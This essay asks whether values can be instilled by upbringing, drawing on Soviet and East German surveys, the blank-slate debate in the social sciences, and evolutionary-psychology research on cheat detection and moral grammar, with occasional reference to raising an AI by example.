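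Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, removed meaning from the task. People only had to remember a set of sequences and reproduce them, and each person's attempts became the next person's material. As the sequences were passed along, they became more structured and came to resemble real languages statistically. The researchers attribute this to the way memory groups items into chunks. A limited memory is presumably inborn, but it isn't a mechanism for grammar.

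So children and adults can both make disorderly material more orderly, and this needs some inborn structure, as any learning does. Whether it needs structure devoted to language is still uncertain. For the argument about AI, the more important result may be that learners who are trying only to copy can still change what they copy. Someone raising an AI by example could not assume that it would learn their values unchanged, even if it was doing its best. But the experimenters also changed the outcome greatly just by choosing which examples the students saw, which is a reason to take a learner's upbringing seriously as well as its built-in structure.

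None of this is evidence about kindness. People could have an inborn grammar and learn all their morals, or the other way round.

### The Soviet attempt to raise selfless people

The "New Soviet Man" was the kind of person Soviet leaders hoped communism would produce. He would put the collective before himself, work hard even if it earned him no more than his neighbour, and have no need for religion. Schools, newspapers and posters promoted this ideal, as did the Young Pioneers, a mass organisation for children, and the Komsomol, its counterpart for young adults. Yudkowsky writes that "no amount of scowling posters and childhood indoctrination" could produce perfect Soviet workers and bureaucrats, though he doesn't use the phrase "New Soviet Man".

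A better test than perfection is whether people who grew up under Soviet rule came closer to the ideal than similar people who did not. No upbringing produces perfect people. Catholic schools don't turn out perfect Catholics, and nobody concludes that they have no effect. If Soviet upbringing brought people no closer to the ideal, the programme failed, but we would still have to find out why. The children also saw how adults behaved. If a teacher praised sacrifice but traded favours for meat, a child who became cynical had learned from the adults' example. In that case the teaching failed because of how the teachers behaved, and the child's genes had little to do with it.

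The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets* (Shiller, Boycko and Korobov, 1991), a telephone survey by economists that put the same questions to random samples of people in Moscow and New York in May 1990. The Muscovites were a little less willing to see money as a way of settling personal problems, and felt less warmly about business. Otherwise the two groups were much alike. In the working-paper version, Shiller and colleagues reported little difference in how much people worried about inequality, or in how much they thought material rewards mattered for getting people to work hard.

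The answer about material rewards counts in Yudkowsky's favour, since people who had absorbed the official ideal ought to have thought such rewards less important than New Yorkers did. But someone can believe that other people need incentives without being selfish, and decades in an economy with weak incentives might well teach someone that they matter. The survey was also done five years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and began his reforms, so we can't infer from it what Muscovites would have said in 1970.

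In 1994 researchers asked people in Tehran the same questions. According to *Popular Attitudes Toward Free Markets in Iran, the Former Soviet Union* (1995), the answers resembled the American and Russian ones on several points, including the importance of incentives. The surveys can't show whether such different societies agreed because human nature is the same in all three or because people in all three have bought and sold things, worked for wages and noticed what makes their colleagues work harder.

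### What East German rule changed

Moscow and New York differed in many ways before communism, which makes it hard to say what communism did. Germany offers a better comparison. The Allies divided it after the war for reasons unrelated to what ordinary Germans wanted, and for 45 years only the East had a communist government. In 1990 the East adopted the West's system. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used a large household survey to see what difference communism had made. In 1997 and 2002, respondents rated who should provide financial security for the old, the ill, the unemployed, families and people who needed care, on a scale from "only the state" to "only private forces".

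East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to say that the state should do it. In 1997 the gap was about 15 to 18 percentage points, depending on the question, after allowing for income, age, education and other differences. It was wider among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions determine what becomes of a person, a basic part of communist teaching.

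Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected the gap to almost disappear in 20 to 40 years, mostly because people would change their minds, and partly because older people would die. That was too optimistic. By 2017 the gap had narrowed further, but mainly because younger people had replaced older ones. On average, individuals' views had hardly moved closer together since 2002. Even among people born after reunification, those with East German parents were more likely to favour the state than those with West German parents, wherever they now lived. Families seem to have passed on an attitude formed in a country that no longer existed when their children were born.

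The economist Sascha Becker and his co-authors urge caution about treating divided Germany as an experiment, because the two parts already differed before the division and many people left the East afterwards. About three million had gone by the time the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked a powerful state may have been the most likely to leave. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argued that migration could not explain the whole gap, because the people who stayed changed their views after 1990. That argument still holds for the years up to 2002, although it would be stronger if the change had continued.

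Communist rule therefore probably had a lasting effect on what people believed, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Yudkowsky's remark that culture is less powerful than Marxist academics used to think. It is unclear how much of this effect came from deliberate teaching. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln mention indoctrination in schools and the press, but also habit, since people who have always relied on the state may come to think it necessary. They add that some people may just have preferred parts of the old system.

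But wanting the state to look after people is different from being willing to look after them oneself. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln mention an experiment by Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann in which groups of three strangers played a game once, anonymously. The East Germans showed less solidarity than the West Germans. A game among strangers is not much like a welfare state, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln warn that the two sets of results are very hard to compare. Other surveys found that shortly after reunification East Germans were less trusting than West Germans but had more equal views of the roles of men and women. So East Germans absorbed some of the official views, but there is no sign that they became more selfless.

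This is consistent with Yudkowsky's narrower claim that "you can't raise self-less humans", which he limits to the childhood environments we know about. The claim is harder to apply to machines. If an AI starts without selfish goals, as he had argued in 2001, its teachers would not face the selfishness that Soviet teachers struggled against in their pupils. But a lack of selfish goals would not be enough to make the lessons work, since a lizard also has no ambition for wealth or office and would learn nothing from the posters.

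## Did the social scientists hold the view attributed to them?

Yudkowsky wrote that culture is less powerful than many Marxist academics used to think, but he didn't name the academics. Tooby and Cosmides quote Émile Durkheim, Clifford Geertz and several anthropologists of the school of Franz Boas, who trained many of the first American anthropology professors. We can judge whether the quotations are fair by comparing them with what these people wrote elsewhere.

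Tooby and Cosmides attribute two claims to the social sciences. The first is that only history and culture can explain why customs differ, for example why the French eat snails and the English mostly don't. The second is that the mind brings nothing to culture except a capacity to absorb it. They think the second claim made the first look reasonable. But someone can believe that customs need a historical explanation without believing that minds are empty, and much of the dispute over whether Tooby and Cosmides caricatured social scientists depends on which of these an author meant.

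Nearly everyone rejected the blank slate, so showing that an author rejected it isn't enough. Even Locke may not have believed in it. *Meet the Flintstones*, a review of Pinker's book in The New Republic, points out that Locke denied inborn ideas and knowledge but accepted inborn powers, tendencies and limitations. Since the SSSM allows for inborn general-purpose machinery, the question is whether these authors thought people were born with anything more specific.

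### Durkheim's "indeterminate material"

Tooby and Cosmides open their account of the SSSM with a passage from Durkheim's *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895). Durkheim first says a reader would be strangely mistaken to conclude that sociologists can ignore man and his faculties, since human nature clearly helps to produce social life. He then withdraws most of this, saying that human nature makes social life possible but does not cause it or give it its form. Individual natures, he writes, are "merely the indeterminate material that the social factor molds and transforms", and contribute only some very general attitudes and vague, plastic predispositions.

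Tooby and Cosmides include the denial when they first quote the passage, but leave it out when they quote the passage again a few pages later.

Durkheim also concedes that society can shape people only if their individual natures are "not resistant" to it. This is much weaker than Yudkowsky's similar-sounding claim that teaching works only on a mind built to respond to it, because a stone doesn't resist teaching but still can't learn. Durkheim treats the ability to take in a culture as a lack of obstacles, whereas Tooby and Cosmides, and Yudkowsky after them, think it requires a good deal of machinery.

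Some of what Durkheim wrote reads best as advice about method. He told sociologists to look for the cause of a social fact among earlier social facts, and he followed this advice in *Suicide* (1897), where he asked why Protestant regions had higher suicide rates than Catholic ones. People in both regions had the same human nature, so he looked at how tightly each community bound its members. A sociologist can make this comparison without any theory of what infants are born with.

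Durkheim's remarks on sexual jealousy and parental love go further. Other writers had assumed that everyone is born with these feelings and used them to explain marriage and the family. Durkheim replied that history shows the feelings are often missing altogether, and that whatever is common to all societies is too vague to explain anything. This is a claim about what people are born with, and it is close to the view Tooby and Cosmides attribute to him.

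In *Is Durkheim the Enemy of Evolutionary Psychology?* (2003), the philosopher Warren Schmaus argues that Durkheim's theory of the categories, basic concepts such as time, space and cause, is compatible with inborn cognitive abilities. Durkheim held that these concepts originate in society. In a book on the theory, Schmaus explains that Durkheim thought no society could exist without them, because moral rules and obligations depend on them. For instance, people can't hold a thief responsible for a loss unless they roughly agree on what it means to cause one. A shared concept of cause could serve this purpose even if every infant were born able to notice that one event brings about another. Schmaus leaves it to neuroscientists to find out whether infants have this ability.

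This shows only that Durkheim's theory allows for inborn cognition, not that he believed in any. It also concerns how people think, while his most extreme statements are about what they feel. In later work he did describe human beings as double, with selfish bodily appetites and a moral side that comes from society. But such appetites fit the SSSM as Tooby and Cosmides define it, since it allows infants a few crude urges.

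Durkheim thought biology had some use in sociology. In *Biology Reinvigorated*, Guille-Escuret quotes him in 1898 defending analogy as a legitimate form of comparison. He complained that "biological sociologists" had inferred the laws of society from the laws of biology, when they should have used biology to check their own studies of society. Guille-Escuret also points out that the founders of the social sciences first had to fight the influence of evolutionary doctrines such as social Darwinism. That gave Durkheim a reason to keep biologists at a distance that didn't depend on believing the mind is empty. Still, the description in the 1992 chapter fits him fairly well.

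### Psychic unity and the school of Boas

Psychic unity was a principle of anthropology more than a century before evolutionary psychologists took it up. Adolf Bastian, a German ethnologist who had travelled the world as a ship's doctor, noticed similar myths and customs among peoples who seemed never to have met. He concluded that people everywhere share a stock of "elementary ideas", which local conditions turn into the particular ideas of each people. So in its early form, psychic unity meant that the mind supplies some of the content of culture. Tooby and Cosmides' account of culture is closer to Bastian's than to those of the social scientists they criticise.

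Boas worked under Bastian at the ethnological museum in Berlin in the 1880s before settling in the United States, where he used the principle against people who ranked the races by intelligence. In *The Mind of Primitive Man* (1911), he argued that the mental characteristics of human beings are much the same all over the world, and that peoples behave differently because they have different histories. This argument depends on minds being alike, but they could be alike and still have a great deal of innate content.

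Boas nevertheless acquired a reputation for believing that the mind starts out blank. An essay in the journal Anthropoetics calls him a theorist of the "cultural tabula rasa", or blank slate. For the views of the Boasians as a group, Tooby and Cosmides rely on Elvin Hatch, who wrote in 1973 that the Boasians had struggled to spread the view that the mind is "almost infinitely malleable". Hatch's statement is a later summary of what a whole school believed, so it is weaker evidence than a statement by Boas himself would be.

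The statements they quote from individual members of the school are mostly about how to explain culture. Robert Lowie wrote that psychology can no more account for culture than gravitation can account for architectural styles. Gravity shapes every building, but it acts equally on Gothic churches and Greek temples, so it can't explain why one has pointed arches and the other has columns. If Lowie meant the comparison seriously, he thought psychology was real and at work everywhere, but couldn't explain the differences that interested him.

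Alfred Kroeber, another of Boas's students, held that only historical events can explain historical events. In his 1917 essay *The Superorganic* he accepted that heredity affects the mind as well as the body, and denied only that it therefore drives civilisation. He also practised as a psychoanalyst for a few years around 1920, which suggests he thought there was more in people's minds than their culture.

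George Murdock, who was not one of Boas's students, wrote in 1932 that cultural phenomena are "in no respect hereditary" and are "without exception" acquired. If culture means whatever people learn from one another, as it did for most anthropologists, his claim is nearly true by definition. In 1945 Murdock published a list of things found in every known culture, including jokes, funeral rites and incest taboos. He argued that human biology and psychology, together with the conditions all people live under, must explain them. Tooby and Cosmides quote the 1932 essay, though they warn that scholars' views change over a lifetime.

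Tooby and Cosmides therefore show that these anthropologists wanted their subject to be independent, but not that they thought minds were empty. In practice the difference may not have mattered much. An anthropologist who never asks what the mind contributes to a custom will write much the same book as one who thinks it contributes nothing, and the 1992 complaint about a lost century of progress would apply to both. But neglecting a question is different from answering it wrongly, and the name "Standard Social Science Model" suggests an agreed answer.

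### Geertz and the general-purpose computer

Tooby and Cosmides take their best-known quotations from Geertz, who also made the strongest protest against their portrayal of social scientists. In 1984 he called the blank slate a straw man, a position "which no one of any seriousness holds". Tooby and Cosmides answered that he had only replaced it with a general-purpose computer.

The phrase "general-purpose computer" is Tooby and Cosmides's own. Geertz wrote that human beings are "desperately dependent" on programs from outside the body. Nearly all of Tooby and Cosmides's quotations from him come from the same essay, which he first published in 1966 and reprinted in his 1973 collection *The Interpretation of Cultures*. Several of these quotations support their reading. He says that without culture human behaviour would be a chaos of pointless acts and exploding emotions, and that concepts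 from outside mould our "formless talents" as we grow up. He grants that we are born with tendencies and dispositions, but says that our ideas, values and even emotions are cultural products manufactured out of them.

Just before that last remark, Geertz writes that genes lay down the ground plans of human life, such as the capacities to speak and to smile. He thinks the capacity to speak is surely innate and the capacity to speak English surely cultural. He also thinks that smiling at something pleasant is partly genetic, while a sardonic smile is mostly cultural. Tooby and Cosmides leave this passage out. Chomsky could have accepted what it says about speech, and an inborn capacity to smile at pleasant things is hardly a general-purpose procedure.

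Tooby and Cosmides use another quotation less fairly. They say the modern concept of culture includes the idea that humanity is "as various in its essence as in its expression". Geertz does write this, but as a thought that anyone who takes cultural variety seriously has to entertain, and he immediately warns that it leads into "perilous waters". If we look for human beings only in their customs, he says, we may lose sight of them altogether. In the rest of the essay, he tries to describe human nature while avoiding that result.

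Geertz gave an evolutionary explanation for why people depend so heavily on culture. He believed that our ancestors were already making tools and living in organised families while the human brain was still growing, so natural selection produced a brain that needs culture to function. Tooby and Cosmides make a similar point with their pool table, but they disagree with Geertz about how much the brain can do without culture.

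Geertz seems to have held a moderate version of the view Tooby and Cosmides attribute to him. He accepted that people are born with some specific capacities, but he credited culture with nearly all of their development into an adult's values and feelings, and showed little interest in how the capacities themselves worked. Tooby and Cosmides also make Geertz and Durkheim look more alike than they were. The Anthropoetics essay points out that the two stand at opposite poles within anthropology. Durkheim looked for laws that hold in every society, while Geertz distrusted such laws and preferred to interpret one place at a time.

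### The instinct debate

Tooby and Cosmides' account is harder to defend when it is applied to the history of psychology. In his doctoral thesis at Durham University, *Evolutionary social psychology, natural history & the history of ideas*, Hampton (2002) concludes that their account is "not reliable" as a history of social psychology. Hampton had admired Cosmides' work when he was a student, and he planned to write his thesis on female aggression until he read a history of evolutionary theories of mind and began to doubt that the SSSM had ever been standard.

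Hampton's main objection is that Tooby and Cosmides ignore the instinct debate of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. William James had made his claim about human instincts in 1890. In 1908 the British psychologist William McDougall based an introduction to social psychology on a list of instincts, including flight, curiosity, pugnacity and parental care, and paired most of them with an emotion. Many writers followed with their own lists, and in 1924 the sociologist Luther Bernard found thousands of proposed instincts in this literature. So social psychologists had once proposed many inborn, content-specific mechanisms. Hampton thinks that evolutionary psychologists may be repeating this episode rather than making substantive advances.

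Tooby and Cosmides have a partial answer. They say that general-purpose learning had dominated psychology for at least 60 years, or since about 1932, when the instinct theorists had already lost. But their claim that the SSSM had been the foundation of the social sciences for nearly a century is harder to defend if a rival theory was so popular for the first third of that period.

The instinct theorists lost to critics who complained that explaining fighting by an instinct to fight told nobody anything. Tooby and Cosmides make the same complaint about the nativists they call incoherent. So some of the psychologists who gave up instincts were rejecting a bad form of explanation, and had not necessarily decided that the mind has no content of its own.

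### Watson, Benedict and Mead

Some did hold this view, or came close, and John B. Watson is the clearest case. He had written about human instincts earlier in his career, but by the mid-1920s he thought psychologists no longer needed the idea. Right after his boast about a dozen healthy infants, he admitted that he was going beyond his facts, and added that his opponents had been doing so for thousands of years. He did think babies were born with three emotions. Loud noises and loss of support caused fear, being held still caused rage, and being stroked caused love. He thought conditioning produced all other adult emotions from these three.

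This closely resembles the psychology that Tooby and Cosmides describe, in which researchers accept a few drives, such as hunger and thirst, but keep them separate from a learning system that treats all subjects alike. Even a reviewer in American Scientist who thought Pinker had staged a battle of straw men agreed that people tend to understate the role of biology in the mind, and said that the classical behaviourists were perhaps the most to blame.

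Ruth Benedict, a student of Boas, came closer to the SSSM than her teacher. In *Patterns of Culture* (1934) she wrote that most people take the shape of their culture because of "the enormous malleability of their original endowment". She thought they would do so almost regardless of what the culture demanded, whether that was piling up possessions, as in America, or the suspicion and rivalry she described on the Northwest Coast. This comes close to saying that people have no innate preference for one way of life over another.

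Benedict qualified this in the same chapter. She wrote that no anthropologist with experience of other cultures had ever thought of people as automatons, and that no known culture had eliminated differences in temperament. She was especially interested in misfits, people whose temperament did not suit the society they were born into and who might have done well in another. Somebody who was entirely the product of a culture could hardly be a misfit in it. But Benedict could believe in these differences between individuals while thinking that human nature as a whole favours no particular way of life.

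Her friend Margaret Mead wrote in 1935 that human nature is "almost unbelievably malleable". Mead became the usual example of an anthropologist who denied biology, largely because of Derek Freeman. He argued in 1983 that she was wrong about adolescence in Samoa, and later that her informants had fooled her. Horowitz, Yaworsky and Kickham (2019), in *Anthropology's Science Wars*, draw on Paul Shankman's history of the affair. Shankman found that Freeman quoted Mead selectively and consistently left out what she wrote about biological influences on behaviour. Pinker had repeated Freeman's criticisms in *The Blank Slate*. In an afterword to the 2016 edition, after reading Shankman, he acknowledged that his account needed to be "modified".

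### How anthropologists replied

When anthropologists answered the evolutionary psychologists, they mostly didn't defend a general-purpose mind. The best-known collection of replies is *Alas, Poor Darwin* (2000), edited by the sociologist Hilary Rose and the neuroscientist Steven Rose. In it the British anthropologist Tim Ingold objects to the idea of an evolved mental design that exists before a person starts to develop. Babies learn to walk, an ability that might seem inborn, with help from adults and on particular kinds of ground, and people in different societies walk differently. Ingold thinks no universal form of walking underlies these differences, and he says the same about mental abilities.

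Tooby and Cosmides agree that every trait needs both genes and an environment. Ingold objects that they then separate the two again by describing a fixed architecture and the information it takes in. He equally rejects the idea that culture pours content into passive minds, so he doesn't fit the SSSM. His argument leaves a difficulty, because children nearly everywhere end up walking on two legs, and chimpanzees raised in human homes don't walk as people do. Something in the child must account for that, whether or not we call it a design.

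Susan McKinnon, an American anthropologist, attacks the content of the proposed mechanisms. In *Neo-liberal Genetics* (2005) she argues that evolutionary psychologists have read the self-interested individual of their own society into human nature. Her main example is kinship. In many societies people become relatives by sharing food, land or care as well as by birth, and she thinks a mechanism that evolved to favour genetic relatives can't account for this variety. She may be right about kinship, but that is little evidence of what Durkheim or Benedict believed, since people can reject one list of inborn mechanisms and still expect another to be right.

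### Surveys of sociologists and anthropologists

Quotations show only what a few prominent scholars wrote. Horowitz, Yaworsky and Kickham (2014), in *Whither the blank slate?*, surveyed 155 sociological theorists to test Pinker's claim that sociologists cling to a blank slate. The theorists were about evenly divided over whether evolutionary reasoning applies to a range of human tendencies, and were least willing to apply it to differences between the sexes.

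Mooney (2014) gives some of the figures in *Liberals deny science, too*, a Washington Post report. Of the sociologists, 81 per cent found it plausible that some people are born with more intellectual potential than others, and 70 per cent thought that sexual orientation has biological roots. Nearly 60 per cent accepted an inborn taste for fat and sugar, and just under half accepted an inborn fear of snakes and spiders. Fewer than half found it plausible that sexual jealousy has a significant evolved component, which Durkheim had doubted more than a century earlier. Only 36.4 per cent found it plausible that men have evolved to be more promiscuous than women.

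The question about intellectual potential is a poor test of the SSSM. In the comments on Isegoria's *Liberals deny science, too* (2014), a blog post about the survey, one reader called the 19 per cent who had not agreed insane and asked how intelligence could have evolved if no genes were involved. Another answered that people can have genes for a trait without differing in them. Genes make us grow legs, but people who have only one leg have usually lost the other in an accident. A sociologist who believed that everyone is born with the same rich mental structure might therefore say no, while one who believed only in general-purpose learning could say yes if they thought some people were born faster learners.

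For the 2019 study, the same researchers wrote to 1,553 professors in American doctoral programmes in anthropology in October 2016 and received 301 usable replies, a response rate of 19 per cent. About 41 per cent of those who replied were cultural anthropologists, the group closest to Geertz and Benedict, and 24 per cent were biological anthropologists, who study subjects such as human evolution and genetics. The table gives the percentages who agreed and disagreed with the first two statements, and who found the last two plausible and implausible.

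| Statement | All | Archaeologists | Biological anthropologists | Cultural anthropologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to explain "universal" features of cultures by evolutionary biology are misguided | 32 / 45 | 30 / 46 | 16 / 67 | 44 / 31 |
| Evolutionary perspectives contribute significantly to explaining key aspects of cultures | 57 / 23 | 61 / 17 | 77 / 8 | 41 / 38 |
| Evolution has given people a prewired taste for fat and sugar | 65 / 17 | 62 / 16 | 83 / 7 | 58 / 22 |
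| Men have an evolved desire for more sexual variety than women | 31 / 38 | 26 / 38 | 45 / 28 | 24 / 45 |

More cultural anthropologists agreed than disagreed that evolutionary explanations of universals are misguided, though those who agreed were still a minority. So a body of opinion roughly like the one Tooby and Cosmides described does exist, in roughly the field where they said it was. But slightly more cultural anthropologists said that evolutionary perspectives make a significant contribution than denied it. The response rate was so low that we can't be sure the respondents were typical. They also answered 24 years after *The Adapted Mind* came out, and some may have changed their minds because of it.

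The researchers also asked about science in general. Tooby and Cosmides had quoted the British anthropologist Edmund Leach, who thought social anthropology was more like an art and that its practitioners should not see themselves as seeking objective truth. Among the anthropologists surveyed, 89 per cent agreed that scientific advances have improved human well-being, and 22 per cent agreed that science is just one way of knowing, no more valid than others. But 54 per cent thought that antiscientific attitudes were undermining their subject, including 85 per cent of biological anthropologists and 31 per cent of cultural anthropologists.

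Opinion also differs between the social sciences, so any remaining standard model isn't shared by all of them. *Scholars who believe nurture trumps nature also tend to doubt the scientific method* (Jarrett, 2017) describes a survey of more than 600 scholars in 22 disciplines. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and political scientists tended to emphasise genetic influences on behaviour, while anthropologists, sociologists and most scholars in the humanities tended to emphasise the environment.

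David Buss and William von Hippel surveyed social psychologists about evolution. According to Quillette's *What Explains the Resistance to Evolutionary Psychology* (2019), nearly all the social psychologists agreed that evolution applies to the human body, but they varied widely on whether it applies to the mind. Their doubts correlated with their opinions on a few sensitive subjects, such as inborn tendencies to violence and psychological differences between the sexes, and had little to do with religion. According to The Psychologist, many of them also rejected the idea of universal, evolved standards of beauty.

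Someone who believed that all inborn machinery works the same way on every subject would have to reject an inborn taste for sugar along with an inborn taste for sexual variety. Most of the anthropologists accepted the taste for sugar, but fewer than a third accepted the taste for sexual variety. They may have thought the evidence for sugar was better. Politics probably mattered too, since both surveys by Horowitz and colleagues found that political identity helped predict the answers, and only 1 per cent of the anthropologists called themselves conservative. Whatever their reasons, most of them seem to have judged evolutionary claims one at a time rather than by a general theory that the mind starts out formless.

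## Does rejecting the blank slate lead to an inborn morality?

Whatever Durkheim and Geertz believed, refuting them would not have proved Tooby and Cosmides right. Even if every social scientist before 1992 had wrongly thought the mind starts out formless, people might be born with thousands of specialised mechanisms, or with a dozen, or with one good learning system and a few leanings. The philosopher Robert Richardson made this objection in his 2007 book *Evolutionary Psychology as Maladapted Psychology*, where he accused Tooby and Cosmides of presenting a false dichotomy between their own theory and one that is obviously untenable.

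Plenty of people held neither view. Karola Stotz and Paul Griffiths, two philosophers of biology, call the school of Tooby and Cosmides "narrow" evolutionary psychology. They point out that other researchers had kept studying the mind's evolution through the 1960s, for example by asking how human emotions evolved. Those researchers didn't believe in the blank slate, and they didn't need to assume that the mind is full of modules to do without it.

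### Peaches and husbands

In 1992 Tooby and Cosmides tried to show that a mind without many specialised mechanisms is impossible, which would defeat the objection. Besides the argument from combinatorial explosion, they argued that different problems need different solutions, so no single mechanism could solve them all. As an example, they wrote in 1994 that a woman who chose a mate using the same tastes she used to choose nutritious food would end up with a very strange mate.

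The philosopher David Buller replies in *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique* that this confuses what people do with the mechanism that makes them do it. He imagines a girl who learns by watching other people and copying them. She sees her parents pick plump, juicy peaches and does the same. Later, she chooses a mate by watching how other women choose and copying them. The same general mechanism has given her quite different standards for peaches and for mates, because she copied different examples.

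Tooby and Cosmides said that no general mechanism could solve different kinds of problems, so Buller needs only one case in which one could. He doesn't claim that people actually learn everything by imitation.

Tooby and Cosmides had already answered a similar example in *Evolutionizing the Cognitive Sciences* (1998). Lawrence Shapiro and William Epstein had pointed out that the same screwdriver can drive a screw in or take it out. Tooby and Cosmides replied that something has to decide how to use the screwdriver, and that this decision depends on telling the two jobs apart. Buller's girl, likewise, has to recognise that choosing fruit and choosing a husband are different activities, and she has to want a peach or a husband. Copying can't supply all of that, but the missing part may be modest, perhaps a few wants and an ability to notice what other people are doing. It need not be a separate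 inborn mechanism for each kind of choice.

In the same reply, Tooby and Cosmides repeated that general methods are inefficient and that most existing ones had failed at tasks such as learning grammar. They also pointed out that what helps with one task can hinder another. For instance, the ideas of belief and desire help us predict people but mislead us about rocks.

The conflict between tasks is real, but it shows at most that a capable mind ends up with specialised parts, and those parts could form as the mind learns.

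### Brains that specialise as they grow

Buller thinks this is roughly what happens. A developing brain grows many more connections than it keeps. The connections that carry the strongest signals, mostly from the senses, survive, and the others die off. According to Buller, genes direct the growth but not the pruning, so experience is responsible for much of the brain's division into specialised regions.

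Buller's main example is face recognition. It occupies a relatively large part of an adult's brain, but infants seem to start with very little of the ability. They will look at any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and they show no preference for a real face over the blobs. This bias gets them looking at faces, and they gradually develop an adult skill that resembles an inborn face module. He compares this to the immune system. The process that makes antibodies evolved, but the particular antibodies in someone's blood depend on which germs that person has been exposed to.

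Tooby and Cosmides can reply that selection often relies on dependable surroundings, as it did in their pool-table example. Every baby's ancestors grew up among faces, so selection could have favoured a bias that works only because faces are there. If so, whether face recognition is inborn depends partly on what "inborn" means. But someone building a machine to recognise faces would still need to know whether to build in the whole skill or only the bias.

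The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks culture builds even more of the mind. Reading becomes fast and specialised with practice, but nobody thinks people evolved to do it, since writing is only a few thousand years old. In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes argues that children learn to work out what other people are thinking in much the same way, through teaching and other contact with adults, though evolutionary psychologists usually consider that ability inborn. Even in her theory, newborns are not indifferent to other people, because children need a "starter kit" to learn from adults. *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?* (Nettle and Scott-Phillips, 2023) summarises this kit as including social motives, special attention to faces and voices, working memory and an ability to learn associations.

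### Dropping the word "evolutionary"

Nettle and Scott-Phillips want psychologists to stop dividing their subject into evolutionary psychology and everything else. They argue that a claim about what memory or conformity is for makes sense only because natural selection favoured ancestors whose minds worked that way. Nearly every psychologist makes such claims, so by this argument Heyes counts as an evolutionary psychologist, and so does Freud, who thought the conscience exists to let people live together.

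On this account, Tooby and Cosmides differ from their rivals mainly in how finely they divide the mind. Biologists had found it useful to study choosing mates, exchanging favours and avoiding predators separately, and Tooby and Cosmides assumed that the mind has separate mechanisms for each. Nettle and Scott-Phillips call this assumption a gambit. It gave researchers many hypotheses to test, but natural selection may not have produced mechanisms that match the biologists' categories.

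Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves, think people have inborn habits of copying, such as doing what most others do or what prestigious people do. Natural selection can favour these habits because they help people on average, even if they sometimes lead a person to copy behaviour that puts them at a disadvantage, such as altruism. Kindness could then be common in every society without any inborn mechanism devoted to it.

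### What a universal custom proves

Some evolutionary psychologists have treated a custom found in every culture as strong evidence of an inborn mechanism. The philosopher Neil Levy disputed this in 2004, drawing on Brian Skyrms's work on how conventions spread. He argued that a convention with even a slight advantage over its rivals can become the norm almost everywhere.

Skyrms gives the example of two people dividing a cake. Each asks for a share, and if the shares add up to more than the whole cake, neither gets anything. Suppose people meet at random, and a third of them are modest and always ask for a third of the cake, another third ask for half, and the rest are greedy and ask for two-thirds. The modest always get what they ask for, so they average a third of a cake. Those who ask for half get it unless they meet someone greedy, which happens a third of the time, so they also average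 a third. The greedy get two-thirds of a cake only when they meet someone modest, so they average two-ninths.

If people gradually copy whoever is doing better, greedy people become rarer. This makes no difference to the modest, but people who ask for half now have fewer clashes and do better than everyone else. In the end, nearly everybody asks for half. A universal custom therefore need not be inborn. A rule of equal division can spread through a whole population born with no sense of fairness, provided people notice who is doing well and copy them. It doesn't always spread, because in a population that is half modest and half greedy, a newcomer who asks for half does worse than either.

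Nettle and Scott-Phillips criticise a different part of Levy's paper, where he writes that if evolutionary psychology is correct, our preferences should stay the same in different environments. They are right that this is a mistake, because conditional responses are central to the theory, but the argument about universals doesn't depend on that claim.

### Siblings and cheats

In 1992, Tooby and Cosmides called the need for content-specific structure a matter of logic. By 2015, they were saying that questions about how specialised the mind is "cannot be answered a priori by theory or logic alone". They had always recommended experiments too, but they later conceded most of what the philosophers wanted. Researchers have to determine how specialised each ability is separately.

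Tooby and Cosmides did this for siblings, with Debra Lieberman. They tested their earlier idea that people treat growing up together as a cue to kinship, and predicted a second cue, seeing one's own mother care for the other child as a baby. Both cues predicted how disgusted people are by the idea of sex with a sibling and how much they will do for that sibling. Years of living together predicted disgust even when the researchers controlled for people's beliefs about who their siblings were. If people had simply learned the incest taboo from adults, their disgust should depend on those beliefs.

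This is fairly strong evidence for a specialised mechanism, and the mechanism works by learning. The mechanism is also an inborn source of something like kindness, although it favours the family.

The better-known example, about cheating, uses a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. People see four cards, showing R, J, 2 and 8, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an R on one side has a 2 on the other. The correct choices are the R and the 8, but in results that Buller cites, only 4 per cent of people chose them. In another version, the cards describe people in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. In that version, 73 per cent correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Cosmides argues that people do better on the second version because they have an inborn mechanism for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting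 its conditions.

To test whether people were reasoning logically or looking for cheats, she invented an island where married men have facial tattoos and only they may eat cassava root, an aphrodisiac. Some people saw the rule reversed: "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Logically, they should have checked the man with the tattoo and the man eating something else. But 67 per cent checked the man without a tattoo and the man eating cassava root, the two who might be cheating.

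Buller denies that these results are good evidence for an inborn mechanism. One difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 2000, is that the card puzzle and the beer puzzle are different tasks. In the first, people test whether a rule is true. In the second, they take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it, which may be easier whatever the rule is about.

### A grammar of right and wrong

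Someone can spot cheats without thinking that cheating is wrong. The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser made a more direct case for inborn morality, based on Chomsky's theory of language. They proposed that everyone has an unconscious moral grammar, a set of principles for judging actions.

Hauser, Mikhail and their colleagues tested the idea on thousands of visitors to a website. In one story, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and a passenger called Denise can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. About 85 per cent of people said this was permissible. In another, one death would again save five, but Frank would have to push a large man off a footbridge into the train's path. Only about 12 per cent said that was permissible.

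Pushing is only part of the explanation. Other people read about a side track that loops back to the main line, so that the train will still kill the five unless something on the loop stops it. Diverting the train onto the loop was approved by 56 per cent when a heavy man's body would stop it, and by 72 per cent when a heavy object would stop it and a man happened to be standing in front of the object. People seem to distinguish harming someone as a means from harming someone as a side effect, but most could not adequately justify their different answers.

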